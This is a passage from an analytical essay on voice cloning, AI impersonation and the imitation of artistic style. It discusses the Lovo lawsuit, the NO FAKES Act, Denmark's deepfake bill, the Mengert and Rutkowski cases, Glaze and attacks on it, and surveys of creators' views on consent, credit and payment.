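The actors filed a new complaint on 31 July 2025, according to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, and Lovo again asked the court to dismiss the case. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Oetken paused the case in May 2026, less than three weeks before the hearing, because Lovo had filed for bankruptcy with estimated assets of $245,224. We therefore don't know how he would have ruled on training.

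A company can also take over a persona using only a name. In March 2026 the journalist Julia Angwin sued the company behind Grammarly, a writing assistant, over a feature that offered automated advice under the names of real writers, living and dead, who had not agreed to it. The company withdrew the feature. Angwin's case doesn't depend on a claim over style, though style is part of how readers recognise a writer. A reader who sees her name above a suggestion will think it is at least the sort of thing she would say, and she never had the chance to disagree with it.

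### What the newer laws forbid

American rules on voices differ from state to state. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which took effect in July 2024, extended the state's protection of names and pictures to voices, including simulated ones. HHR Art Law's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025) quotes the US Copyright Office's conclusion that new federal legislation is "urgently needed".

The US Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would give every individual a property right over highly realistic digital replicas of their voice or appearance. The Senate Judiciary Committee amended the bill and approved it unanimously in June 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). On 30 September its sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that Cruz blocked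 it, although he had voted for the bill in committee.

Denmark's law is also still a bill. The government published drafts that were to take effect in March and then July 2026, but both dates passed. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reported its introduction on 8 October. According to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026), the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, has found that someone turned a picture of her into a video, and she hopes the law will take effect at the new year. Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles* explains that Cyprus has already adopted a right modelled on the Danish one, without public consultation or parliamentary debate.

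The table compares the ELVIS Act with the Danish drafts and with the NO FAKES bill as its sponsors introduced it.

| | ELVIS Act | Danish drafts | NO FAKES bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Unauthorised use of a person's voice or likeness, and tools made mainly to produce a particular person's voice or likeness | Publishing realistic digital imitations without consent | Publishing unauthorised replicas, and products designed or marketed to make them of specific people |
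| Whom it protects | Any individual | Any individual, including foreigners | Any individual |
| After death | 10 years, then as long as commercial use continues | 50 years | 10 years, renewable up to 70 |
| Training on recordings | No rule | No rule | No rule |

All three go further than the Midler ruling, because they protect people who aren't famous. The two American laws also cover some of the tools used to make replicas, but probably not general-purpose ones. The NO FAKES bill covers products designed mainly to imitate "a specifically identified individual", and it expressly shields other products from liability for what their users publish. A website built to produce one singer's voice would be liable. A service that clones whoever is speaking in an uploaded clip would probably not be, unless it advertised itself with particular people's voices. This gap is large because three seconds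 of speech are now enough to clone a voice.

Lovo might also have avoided liability, because the bill holds a company like Lovo liable only if it knew that a replica was unauthorised or deliberately avoided finding out. Lovo insisted that it had permission, though the actors could answer that Lovo's own staff had made the promises.

Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro (2026) raise a different problem with the Danish approach. They argue that copyright law is the wrong place to protect a face or a voice, because its purpose is to encourage people to create works, and a face or a voice isn't something people need encouragement to create. The Danish government's reasons are practical. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) explains that the law would let people use the EU's existing procedures for getting illegal content removed from online platforms. The criticism is right in theory,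 but a person shown in a fake video will care more about how quickly it is removed.

### Satire, biography and news

Cruz told the Senate that the bill was not ready. He worried that it might cover satire from sites like *The Onion*, or the AI-generated videos that President Trump shares. Impressionists have always made up lines for politicians without asking permission, and politicians who could forbid impressions would mostly forbid unflattering ones. Biographers and news programmes also have good reasons to portray people who don't want to be portrayed.

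The drafters reply that the bill already exempts such work. It allows replicas in genuine news and public affairs programmes, and in commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody. Documentaries and biographical works may use them, even with some fictional elements, unless the replica creates the false impression that the person took part. None of these exemptions applies to sexually explicit replicas. Senator Chris Coons, another sponsor, said that no other AI-related bill was as ready to go.

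This reply is fairly good in principle. The bill covers only highly realistic imitations, so a cartoon or a bad impression is safe. But few disputes over a satirical video would reach a judge before people lost interest in it. A platform that receives a valid complaint avoids liability by taking the video down and, for some platforms, also removing later copies with the same digital fingerprint. A platform that leaves the video up has to rely on its own judgment that the satire is genuine, so most will probably remove it. The version introduced in May does at least let uploaders contest a removal, according to *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office.

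Denmark's draft law has a broader exemption. According to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026), it covers caricature, satire, parody and criticism of those in power, unless the imitation is misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. Some satire works because people briefly believe it, so somebody would have to decide when it becomes misinformation.

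The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objects from the opposite direction. It argues that the American bill could harm performers because they can license their voice or likeness to a film studio or record label. Complete Music Update (2026) notes that the bill restricts such deals, but that the group thinks the restrictions are too weak. While a performer is alive, a licence can last at most ten years and must be in writing, with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, unless a union agreement governs it. A singer who signs at nineteen because the label won't take her otherwise could still be bound until she is twenty-nine.

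### Replicas of the dead

The GDPR doesn't protect the dead, although EU countries may pass their own rules. In January 2024 an American comedy podcast released an hour-long special in the voice of the comedian George Carlin, who had died in 2008. The special opened with a statement that it was an imitation, so it deceived hardly anyone. Carlin's estate sued, and the podcast's makers agreed to take the recording down.

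The imitation may have wronged Carlin himself and not only his family, even though he will never hear the jokes or miss the money. People care what happens to their names after they die, and most of us think that a promise to a dying friend still binds us afterwards. Carlin spent his career choosing his words very carefully. If imitations become common enough, audiences may no longer know which jokes were his, and he can't correct them as a living comedian could.

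The laws mostly turn this interest into something heirs own. Under the NO FAKES bill, the right lasts ten years after death. The owner can then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years in total, but only by showing that the voice or likeness is still in authorised public use. A singer's estate that keeps releasing material could therefore hold the right for 70 years, while the private man's family would lose it after ten. This makes sense for protecting an income, but much less sense for protecting the dead from being made to say things they never said, since the private man has as much interest in that as the singer. The Danish drafts avoid the problem by giving everyone 50 years.

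Heirs may also agree to things that the dead person would have hated. The actor Robin Williams guarded against this by restricting the use of his image for 25 years after his death. Under the American bill, people could do something similar by leaving the right to someone they trust, but most people don't write a will with their voice in mind.

### When someone records a voice for one purpose and trains on it for another

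None of these laws has a rule on training, and there is an argument that none is needed, because a persona is what other people recognise. If a model learns from thousands of speakers and produces a voice that resembles none of them, it has taken over nobody's persona. On this view, the speakers' interest begins only when someone can recognise one of them in the output.

Lehrman's recordings are a good test because Lovo allegedly used them both to clone his voice and to train its software more generally. If Lovo had done only the general training, nobody would have heard him on a podcast, and Kyle Snow would not exist. Lehrman would still have a serious complaint, since Lovo had promised to use the recordings only for research. But he could make the same complaint if he had sold Lovo recordings of birdsong on the same terms. It concerns the broken promise and the purpose the recordings were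 used for, and doesn't depend on the voice being his.

The speakers whose recordings trained VALL-E had no such promise. The recordings came from LibriVox, whose volunteers read old books aloud and release the recordings into the public domain. A volunteer who read Jane Austen for strangers to enjoy may well dislike having helped to build a cloning tool. Her objection deserves an answer, but unless the tool speaks in her voice, it is about control over her recordings rather than her persona. Courts may soon have to consider the same distinction. Tech Jacks Solutions describes a class action in which voice actors accuse Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia of training voice assistants and narration tools on their recordings without permission.

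The argument fails if the model can reproduce a speaker. The EDPB's comparison of two versions of a model would work here too. If only the version trained with the volunteer's recordings can produce her voice from her name alone, without a clip, then the training has put her persona into the model. Both versions might clone her equally well from a three-second clip, but that would show only a general ability to clone voices.

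An outputs-only rule also fails for a clone that a company has made but not yet used. In the kind of bankruptcy that Lovo entered, a trustee sells what the company owns to pay its creditors. If Kyle Snow is still on a server, a buyer could acquire the means to make Lehrman's voice say anything, and under an outputs-only rule he would have to wait until the buyer did so. It would be better to let him demand the clone's deletion now and to require his consent before anyone tunes a model on his voice.

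## Artistic and literary style: is imitation by a model a wrong?

Hardly anyone can speak in Paul Lehrman's voice without software, but a patient student could learn the illustrator's style, the recognisable manner of her drawings as a group. That style might consist of a thin, broken line, large areas of solid black and faces with almost no features.

A style is different from a work, such as a particular drawing. Someone who traces an illustrator's drawing of a harbour copies a work, while someone who draws a lighthouse with her linework and use of black copies only her style. A genre is a manner that many people share, with no single source. *Elements of Style* (Sobel, 2024) notes that in 2020 an American court rejected a plaintiff's claim to own the anime style. A style can identify its maker, as a persona does, but other people can adopt it sincerely and make their own work in it.

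The borders of a style are blurry. Sobel, a legal scholar, defines style as a "constellation of expressive choices" that runs through a work or a group of works. In *Glaze*, Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) found no clear way to define style mathematically, partly because different styles depend on different features. Impressionism, for example, probably depends mostly on colour, and cubism on shape.

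### How a name comes to stand for a manner

Developers train image generators on captioned pictures. Software converts each picture into a list of numbers, and the generator learns to predict those numbers from the caption. The training data included many pictures by Greg Rutkowski, a Polish painter of fantasy scenes, with his name attached. His name therefore became a good predictor of what those pictures have in common, such as dramatic light, and a prompt that includes his name produces new pictures with the same qualities. Prompting with a name mostly fails for artists with little work online, so the illustrator may be fairly safe from a general model.

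Fine-tuning removes that safety. An imitator collects pictures by one artist, captions each with her name or an invented tag, and trains an existing model a little further until prompts containing that name or tag produce images in her style. Shan and colleagues report that about 20 pictures and 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card are enough. Kang, Park and colleagues note in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (2026) that even a single artwork can be enough.

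Language models mostly learn without captions, but authors' names appear on title pages, in reviews that quote their work and above parodies of it. A prompt that names Hemingway therefore makes short, plain sentences more likely. In 2025 Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon had chatbots and trained writers imitate 50 award-winning authors in short passages. Expert readers, who did not know who or what had written each passage, strongly preferred the human imitations when the chatbots worked only from prompts. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the model's imitations, which cost a median of $81 per author, for both style and quality.

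### Hollie Mengert

In October 2022 the illustrator Hollie Mengert learned that a Reddit user called MysteryInc152 had fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 32 of her illustrations and published the model for anyone to download. People used it to generate pictures in her style by adding "holliemengert artstyle" to the end of a prompt. Baio (2022) interviewed both of them for *Invasive Diffusion*.

Mengert said she would have refused if anyone had asked her. She could not have given permission for all the pictures anyway, because clients such as Disney and Penguin Random House owned some of them. The model could imitate brush textures and pick up some colours and shapes, which she called the most superficial part of art. But she prides herself on expressive, relatable characters, and she did not see in its images the decisions she would have made. "I didn't see myself in it," she said. She was most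 troubled that the tool carried her name, and she suspected that its maker had thought of her as a brand rather than as someone whose drawings reflect her life.

The maker was Ogbogu Kalu, a mechanical engineering student in Canada who wanted to make comics but could not draw. He discovered Mengert's work while helping another user who was struggling to imitate it. The training took about two and a half hours and cost less than $2. Kalu thought it was legal, and he argued on Reddit that the moral line between using Stable Diffusion and tuning it on one artist was arbitrary. When Baio asked whether artists should have any say, Kalu hesitated, then said that this case was different because it "directly uses the work of the artists themselves to replace them".

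The next day, after hearing that Mengert was unhappy, Kalu renamed the model Illustration-Diffusion and added a note that she had no connection with it. He said he had used her name because he did not want to hide whose work the model relied on. Two days later he released another model, trained on 40 images by the comic artist James Daly III.

Mengert thought the imitations were poor. If they missed her decisions, the model had taken less of her style than its name suggested. But Sobel calls the same pictures striking. In a survey by Shan and colleagues, several artists who could spot the flaws in such imitations doubted that the public would. An art director in a hurry may accept an imitation that captures only the surface of her style. Flaws in an imitation that carries her name also strengthen another complaint, that it gives people a false idea of her work.

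### Greg Rutkowski and Studio Ghibli

Stable Diffusion could imitate Rutkowski without fine-tuning. Soon after its release in August 2022, users found that adding his name to prompts improved their fantasy scenes. By September his name had appeared in about 93,000 prompts on Lexica, a search site for generated images, compared with about 2,000 for Picasso. Many of these users probably wanted better images and did not particularly want his style. Goetze (2024) reports in *AI Art is Theft* that Rutkowski and other artists say interest in their commissioned work has fallen. Their accounts do not establish how much of the fall imitation caused, but it plausibly contributed.

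In March 2025 OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT. Within days, users had turned many family photos and memes into pictures that resembled the films of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio. Hardly any of them would otherwise have paid Ghibli to draw these pictures, so lost commissions cannot be the main complaint. The White House then posted a picture, in the same style, of an immigration officer arresting a weeping woman. The studio, famous for gentle films, had no say in that use of its style, though a satirist attacking the arrests could have drawn the same picture.

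### The argument that training is theft

Goetze, a philosopher, examines what artists mean when they call AI art theft. It cannot literally be a heist, because the artists still have their pictures. Generators occasionally reproduce a training picture, but too rarely for plagiarism of that kind to be the main objection. Imitating someone's style can be a form of plagiarism too, since the imitator takes credit for a manner that someone else developed. But that would condemn only some uses of a generator. Goetze therefore rests the case on stolen labour:

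1. Artists own their creative labour, and so they own the works they make with it.
2. Using what someone owns, without consent and outside any accepted custom, is theft, even if the owner keeps the original.
3. Developers used artists' works to build image generators without their consent.
4. No accepted custom covered this use. Artists share pictures for others to enjoy and learn from.

It follows that the training was theft. Goetze compares the developer to a baker who uses stolen grain and gains no right to it by working hard on the cake.

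Most people would hesitate to accept the premise that defines theft, because theft normally leaves the owner with less. Goetze replies that the wrong is disregarding the owner's consent. That is a serious complaint, but it is the Kantian objection to using people without asking, and calling it "theft" adds little. The Prindle Institute suggests that artists more often have a free-rider complaint, since developers profit from their work without paying.

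In *Is AI Art Theft?* (*Philosophy & Technology*, 2024), Shoemaker replies to the theft argument that human artists also learn from other people's pictures and imitate their styles, so a right strong enough to stop training would also stop artists from doing this. Bozenhard (2026), in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, treats this as the central difficulty for anyone who wants to restrict training. Copyright forbids copying, but a right to forbid every use of a picture would be more like a patent. Under such a right, the illustrator might need licences from everyone who had ever influenced her.

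Goetze's best answer is the premise about custom. Artists expect other artists to borrow from them, but they never had a similar understanding with companies that collect billions of pictures. This separates the two cases, although a new custom might one day permit training.

Even if the theft argument succeeds, it doesn't show that imitating a style is wrong. Suppose a company pays ten illustrators to draw in Mengert's style and trains a model only on their drawings. The company has used none of her pictures, but its customers can now get pictures like hers for almost nothing. If she still has a complaint, it can't be that the company stole her labour. The theft argument also applies to a model that was trained on her pictures but never imitates anyone.

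### Style as part of someone's identity

Publicity law might explain the remaining complaint, because some styles identify their makers as clearly as a face does. On this view, a company that sells an artist's style sells part of her identity. Sobel notes that the artists who sued Stability AI in California in 2023 included a publicity claim.

The cartoonist Sarah Andersen, one of those artists, had to tell angry readers that she had not written the racist messages far-right trolls had edited into her comics. Soon afterwards she learned that image generators could imitate aspects of her black-and-white style. Goetze points out that better imitations would let people harass her this way on a much larger scale.

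Andersen's complaint is strong, but it is about deception, because readers believed she had made the comics. If a cartoonist openly used her style under his own name to express a different message, nobody would attribute it to her. The identity argument therefore supports a right against passing off imitations as hers, and probably against using her name to sell them. It doesn't easily extend to the style itself, for the same reason that Scarlett Johansson should not be able to silence an actress whose natural voice resembles hers.

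### "You can't copyright style"

Sobel argues that some of what people call style is copyrightable some of the time, although defenders of image generators often say that nobody can copyright a style. Their claim treats all style as ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. Copyright does protect expression, the particular way someone carries out an idea. If style consists of expressive choices, a combination of them may qualify for protection even when each choice alone is too ordinary. Courts also regularly look across several works by the same person to decide what is protectable.

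In 1987 a New York court found that the poster for the film *Moscow on the Hudson* infringed Saul Steinberg's 1976 *New Yorker* cover, which shows the world as seen from Ninth Avenue. The judge called style one ingredient of expression, but the poster had also copied particular buildings. Kalu's images differ from Mengert's in composition and share mainly an overall look, so her case would be harder.

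Judges have to compare two pictures element by element and also judge by eye whether they look the same as a whole. They often say they can't do the element-by-element comparison. Sobel points out that image generators are good at reproducing the kind of similarity that is hardest to put into words.

Sobel describes American law and does not claim that it should protect style. The argument deprives developers of an easy defence, but it cannot show that imitation is wrong.

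### Is a model like an apprentice?

Most people see nothing wrong with an apprentice studying a master's pictures without a licence and imitating them for years, even if the apprentice ends up competing for the same clients. Changing this example one step at a time helps show what makes a model different.

Suppose she keeps copies of the master's pictures on her laptop and traces them for practice. Developers also make copies to train on, but few artists would object to hers, so copying can't be the main problem. Now suppose she is a prodigy who finishes a picture every minute. Her rivals may despair, but she hasn't wronged them. Speed matters only through its effect on other people's work.

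If she could pass her skill to a million strangers overnight, as Kalu did when he published his model, the comparison would begin to fail. Artists tolerate borrowing partly because each borrower needs years of practice and can then make only so many pictures. A custom that developed under those limits does not automatically apply once they are gone. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* proposes a new right over AI training for a similar reason, which is that these systems can process vast quantities of material.

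Scale also changes the effect on the master's income. An apprentice who learns from the master's pictures takes a few commissions, while a model trained on them might take most. Losing clients to a competitor isn't normally a wrong, and power looms ruined many hand weavers. But the looms didn't require the weavers' cloth as raw material, whereas artists supply the pictures that make their replacement possible. Goetze adds that the gains go largely to technology companies and the losses to people who were already earning little.

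This kind of harm has begun to come up in American copyright law. *The New Art Forgers* (Geddes, 2026) describes the US Copyright Office's suggestion that training might infringe copyright if the outputs "dilute the market" for similar works, even without closely resembling any of them. Judge Chhabria, in California, made a related argument a month later, in June 2025, but ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had too little evidence of such harm. The harm to artists also has to be weighed against the benefit to people like Kalu, who could not have afforded an illustrator for a whole series of comics.

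Reciprocity matters too. A good apprentice credits her teachers and eventually develops something that they and others can borrow. A company that sells subscriptions to an image generator usually returns nothing to the artists whose names its users type. Kalu gave his model away, but it is of little use to Hollie Mengert, who can already draw in her own style.

Bozenhard instead distinguishes people from models by responsibility. People are responsible for how they draw on others' work, so we can praise James Joyce for what he did with Homer, blame a plagiarist, and ask either for reasons. A model cannot give reasons or deserve blame. One could object that developers and users can, but Bozenhard answers that responsibility may be spread too widely among them. That is plausible for a general model, but Kalu was one identifiable person, and he answered for his choices when Baio phoned him.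 The distinction is therefore least useful for deliberate imitation like his.

Bozenhard also discusses an argument by James McIntyre that better explains why a restriction on training need not extend to apprentices. People have a right to freedom of thought, and nobody can look at a picture and be sure of learning nothing from it. A model has no such right, and a developer can leave the picture out of the training data. This removes the main obstacle to a rule against training, but it isn't a reason to have one, and McIntyre himself doubts that artists' ownership of their works extends that far. The reason for a rule has to come from scale, together with substitution and the lack of reciprocity.

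### Four hard cases

A model that imitates Van Gogh takes no commissions from him, and nobody objects to students who imitate him. The South Korean illustrator Kim Jung Gi is a harder case. He died in October 2022, and within days someone had published a model trained on his drawings as a homage. His family and friends had good reason to find this callous. But a dead artist's own livelihood is no longer at stake, and an imitation that nobody attributes to him doesn't make him appear to say things he never said, as a cloned voice does. The remaining claims are mostly that people should not pass off new pictures as his and should show some decency towards the bereaved.

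OpenAI said in 2025 that ChatGPT would refuse to imitate individual living artists but would allow broader studio styles. Much of what people recognise as Studio Ghibli's style comes from Hayao Miyazaki, who was alive at the time. But his colleague Isao Takahata made films that looked quite different, and hundreds of animators and background painters also contributed, so none of them could fairly claim the whole style. If the studio could claim it as a company, it might forbid its former animators to draw the way it trained them to. Even so, OpenAI's distinction is hard to defend, because each contributor to a shared style still has some claim to it, though a smaller one.

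Suppose the illustrator took her solid blacks from Aubrey Beardsley, who had learned from Japanese prints, and her broken line from a teacher, so that only the combination is her own. If artists had exclusive rights over their styles, the teacher could sue her, and so could any company that bought the rights to enough old drawings. The strongest reason against a general right over style is that the artists it was meant to protect would face most of the claims.

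**Describing a style without naming the artist.** A user might ask for a thin, broken ink line, solid blacks and faces without features, and get a picture that looks like a particular illustrator's work. If he has never heard of her, he hasn't wronged her. Another user might keep her website open and adjust his description until the pictures match. He is deliberately imitating her, and a rule like the one in the Midler case could in principle cover him. But she would struggle to prove that he imitated her deliberately, and she may have lost work in both cases, since either user might otherwise have hired her.

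### What Glaze does

Some artists have tried to prevent imitation themselves. Glaze, a free program from Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago, makes small changes to a picture before the artist posts it. It first picks a target style that is clearly unlike the artist's own, such as Van Gogh's oil painting. An image generator then repaints the picture in that style while keeping the subject. Finally, Glaze looks for a faint change to the original that makes a model read it as if it were the repainted version:

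minimise ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(Ω(x, T))‖², with the visible change kept below p

Here x is the original picture, δ is the change, T is the target style and Ω(x, T) is the repainted version. Φ is the software that turns a picture into features, and p limits how visible the change is. Because the original and the repainted version show the same subject, the change mainly affects style. A model fine-tuned on the altered pictures then links the artist's name to the wrong style.

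In the first tests, four working artists supplied unpublished pictures. Other artists judged that imitation had failed 4.6% of the time without Glaze and 94.3% of the time with it. When artists had protected only a quarter of their online work, 87.2% of the artists the researchers surveyed still rated the protection as successful.

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. They imitated ten artists, using 18 protected pictures by each, and asked online workers to compare the results with imitations based on unprotected pictures. The workers would prefer the imitation from protected pictures half the time if protection made no difference, and almost never if it worked perfectly. With Glaze, they preferred it about 30% of the time, even though the researchers had not tried to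 defeat the protection and had only used a different fine-tuning script.

The researchers then added random noise to the protected pictures and ran them through a standard program for enlarging images, which also removes noise. The median figure rose to 40%. Most of the judges were not artists, because few artists would take part in a study that might discredit the tools, but many clients aren't artists either.

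Glaze's makers responded with version 2.1, which resists these particular attacks. *GLEAN* (2024) soon reported promising results against that version too. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) analyses Glaze with LightShed, a program that estimates and subtracts the added pattern. Hönig and colleagues argue that the imitator has the advantage, because an artist has to choose her protection before she posts, while an imitator who has saved the picture can wait for a better way to remove it.

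Protection also varies from one picture to the next. Kang and colleagues tested six similar methods, though not Glaze, on 300 artworks. They counted a picture as protected if about half the imitations lost the style or were too distorted to use. With the same settings for every picture and a limit on visible changes, 17.8% of the artworks fell short on one measure of style, as did 48.4% of the quarter hardest to protect. Choosing settings for each picture reduced the overall failure rate to 3.8%. But when an imitator used strong cleaning software, no setting protected many of the pictures. Glaze may still deter someone who would give up after one poor result, but an artist who posts more freely because she trusts it could end up worse off.

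### Would blocking names be enough?

An opinion piece in The Art Newspaper (2024) argues that users do the imitating, not AI companies. That is partly right, but a company that can easily refuse a prompt shares responsibility for the output. Blocking artists' names would meet Mengert's main objection and stop users from adding Rutkowski's name to prompts just to improve image quality. It would not affect apprentices who copy artists' work in their sketchbooks. The block should apply only to requests for new pictures, so that students can still ask how Rutkowski lights a scene.

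Users can get around a block on artists' names by describing a style, misspelling a name or uploading an example. A block also does little once people can download a model and run it themselves. Stable Diffusion's second version, released in November 2022, responded much less to Rutkowski's name. Goetze says that Stability AI disabled the imitation after Rutkowski objected. But the company had also replaced the part of the model that interprets prompts, which made other artists' names less effective too. In 2023 a user restored the effect with a small add-on trained on Rutkowski's pictures.

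The add-on and Kalu's model justify a rule about training. Each was made to imitate one living artist and depended on that artist's pictures, so the objection that a single person's work hardly matters does not apply. Publishing or selling such a model should require the artist's permission, as it should for a clone of Lehrman's voice. The rule would not stop people from making these models privately, but it would give Mengert grounds to have the model taken down, whatever its name.

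It would not have helped Rutkowski in 2022, when a general model imitated him without special tuning. Blocking his name would have dealt with the most obvious part of that imitation. He could still have complained that Stability AI had used his pictures without asking or paying him, and an artist with no recognisable style could make the same complaint.

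## What artists and writers ask for: consent, credit and payment

Many creators ask AI developers for "consent, credit and compensation". The lawyer Monica Boța-Moisin coined the phrase in 2017 for the protection of Indigenous peoples' cultural property, and artists and writers later used it against generative AI. *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues, 2025) defines consent as free and informed permission from the person whose work trains the model, credit as open acknowledgement of that person's contribution, and compensation as something given in return, not necessarily money.

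Kyi and colleagues interviewed 20 professionals in visual art and design, writing, and programming for an hour each. They concluded that the demands for consent, credit and payment are less straightforward than the public debate suggests. Twenty interviews can't show how common a view is, but these demands are understandably hard to apply.

The person entitled to give consent may not be the one who made the work. A programmer's employer usually owns her code, so an AI developer could get valid permission without asking her. Creators value credit enough that, in research cited by Kyi and colleagues, they gave up some pay to be named. American copyright law gives them no general right to be named, while most other countries protect it as one of an author's "moral rights". But a list of everyone whose pictures trained an image generator would be too long for anyone to read, and people may not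 welcome being named more prominently. Ogbogu Kalu named his model after Hollie Mengert partly to be open about whose work it relied on, but she was most troubled by seeing her name on it. Calling for compensation doesn't settle how much a developer owes or how to divide the money.

### What writers told interviewers

For *Creative Writers’ Attitudes on Writing as Training Data for Large Language Models*, Gero, Desai and colleagues (2025) interviewed 33 writers from the United States and Canada. They sought a mix of writers, from those with large publishers to those who post fan fiction for free, and from those who never use AI to those who use it regularly. The sample shows the range of writers' reasons but not how common each one is.

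The writers described themselves as part of a creative chain, learning from other writers and influencing others in turn, and they weren't sure whether a language model belongs in it. They wanted respect for work that takes time and expertise. They also thought AI could not reproduce how people write, because people draw on their bodies and emotions. They felt they had little control over what technology companies do with their writing, and they struggled to say what one person's books contribute to a model trained on so much else. Some cared more about the effects on the whole industry than about the effects on themselves.

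Early in their study, Gero and colleagues found that some writers cared a great deal about who was collecting the text. They then began asking everyone whether it mattered if the collector was a company, a non-profit or a research group. They concluded that writers worry more about imbalances of power than about the technology.

Writers' organisations disagree about AI training on writers' work without permission. At the end of 2023 the Authors Guild, a professional body, surveyed 2,400 of its members and reported almost universal opposition to it. The Authors Alliance, which represents authors who write for the public benefit, told the US Copyright Office that such training is mostly lawful and that a licensing scheme would be unworkable and bad policy. The disagreement isn't surprising, because an academic who wants as many readers as possible has less to lose from training than a novelist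 who lives on royalties.

### A survey of artists from 2023

Between March and September 2023, Lovato, Zimmerman and colleagues, based mainly at the University of Vermont, surveyed 459 people who identified as artists (*Foregrounding Artist Opinions*, 2024). They recruited some through social media, flyers and emails to artists' groups, and the rest through a panel run by the survey company Qualtrics.

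Of these artists, 80% agreed that developers should have to disclose in detail what art they train on. Sixty-two percent agreed that AI was a threat to art workers, 45% agreed that it was a positive development for art, and 22% agreed with both statements. The researchers also asked what compensation would be fair for training on the artists' work.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| No payment needed, but for-profit companies shouldn't profit | 22.8% |
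| Would donate the work | 17.6% |
| A share of profits other than the model maker's alone | 13.8% |
| A flat fee | 11.8% |
| A share of the model maker's profits | 11.0% |
| Not comfortable with any option | 9.0% |
| No payment needed, but nobody else should profit | 5.8% |
| No payment needed | 4.7% |
| Something else, including a tax | 3.4% |

In the survey by Lovato and colleagues, 51% of artists didn't need payment, but only about 29% chose an answer that objects to other people's profits. The paper describes the whole 51% as caring about who profits, though that figure includes artists who would donate their work and those who simply said they needed no payment. Even so, the most popular single answer was to require no payment but rule out the companies that build most of the leading models.

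Surveys that ask about payment differently get different results. According to Arts Law's *Answering the AI Question*, 75% of respondents to an Australian survey agreed that creators should be compensated for training. In the Vermont survey, where respondents chose from a list of options, only 37% picked some form of payment. People can agree that creators should be paid and still prefer another option. One Australian respondent saw no need for payment if an artist's work had only a small influence on the result.

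Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein (2025), in *When Algorithms Meet Artists*, reanalysed the answers of 252 practising US artists from the Vermont survey. Support for disclosure was again about 81%. Artists were much more divided over who should own an AI image in their recognisable style. Among all 459 in the original survey, 41% said it should belong to them and 36% disagreed.

The reanalysis also shows that artists seldom agree on every question. The 252 artists gave 137 different combinations of answers on threat, usefulness, disclosure, ownership and compensation. Only 18 artists gave the most common combination. They thought AI was both a threat and a good thing for art, wanted disclosure, and claimed ownership of images in their style, but would still donate their work for training. Seven others also saw a threat and claimed ownership, but they saw no benefit and wanted a share of the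 revenue. Another ten saw no threat, opposed compulsory disclosure and would donate their work.

The survey's sample and age limit what these figures can show. Of the 252 artists, 108 were painters and only six were illustrators, although a publisher can replace a book illustration with a generated image far more easily than a collector can replace an oil painting. The answers are three years old, and image generators have improved greatly since. Artists who had used AI models were nearly three times as likely as those who hadn't to call AI both a threat and a benefit. Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein suggest that experience leads to more nuanced views, but artists with mixed views may be more willing to try the models.

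### What the public and AI practitioners think

In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) asked 212 members of the public and 76 AI practitioners from academia and industry whether companies should be allowed to train on public data without the explicit consent of copyright holders. Among the public, 90% were against and 4% in favour. Among practitioners, 64% were against and 31% in favour.

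The participants chose to take part in 2025 after seeing the survey on university mailing lists, social media or a site where people swap surveys. Most lived in Europe, and 30% of the public group worked in technology outside AI. The figures therefore don't represent any country's population. But a few unusual respondents can't explain a gap as wide as 90% to 4%, and the technology workers' answers did not differ significantly from those of the rest of the public group.

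The practitioners' answers are more surprising because nearly two-thirds of them opposed taking data without consent, even though, as Loakman and Lin point out, people who build AI may gain from easy access to it. Neither group had to say what it would give up, such as a cheaper or more capable chatbot, for a rule requiring consent.

People's views about ownership also depend on their own stake. *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (Lima and Redmiles, 2024) reports on a competition in which some of the 432 participants made images with an AI model and others judged them. Participants mostly attributed authorship and copyright to the model's users and to the artists whose work had trained it. Those who made images rated their own too favourably, especially when prize money depended on the ratings. Artists who say they should own images in their style may have a similar bias,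 and so may developers who say artists are owed nothing for those images.

### Four interests behind the complaints

Suppose a developer writes to the illustrator, explains what it is building, and asks to train on her drawings. It offers to name her on a public list and pay her a fee. We can see what she might care about by changing one part of the offer at a time.

A developer that pays and credits an illustrator without asking her permission ignores her interest in **authorship**. She may want to decide what happens to the drawings she made, even when she has no money at stake. A novelist defends the same interest when she refuses to let an arms manufacturer quote her book in an advert, whatever the fee.

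If it asks and pays but leaves her off the list, she loses **acknowledgement**. Its value is partly practical, because clients find illustrators through their credits. But an amateur who will never sell a drawing may want acknowledgement too.

If an AI developer asks an artist's permission and credits her but pays her nothing, she misses out on a share of the gains. Some artists don't mind this when nobody else is getting rich either, so the complaint is often about unequal treatment rather than the amount.

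A developer can get a creator's consent, credit her and pay her, and she can still end up out of work if the publisher that used to hire her subscribes to the model instead. The slogan "consent, credit and compensation" leaves out **protection from being replaced**, although this may be what worries creators most. Kyi and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of creative-industry executives in which 75% expected generative AI to eliminate, reduce or merge jobs.

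### Is a livelihood an interest in one's data?

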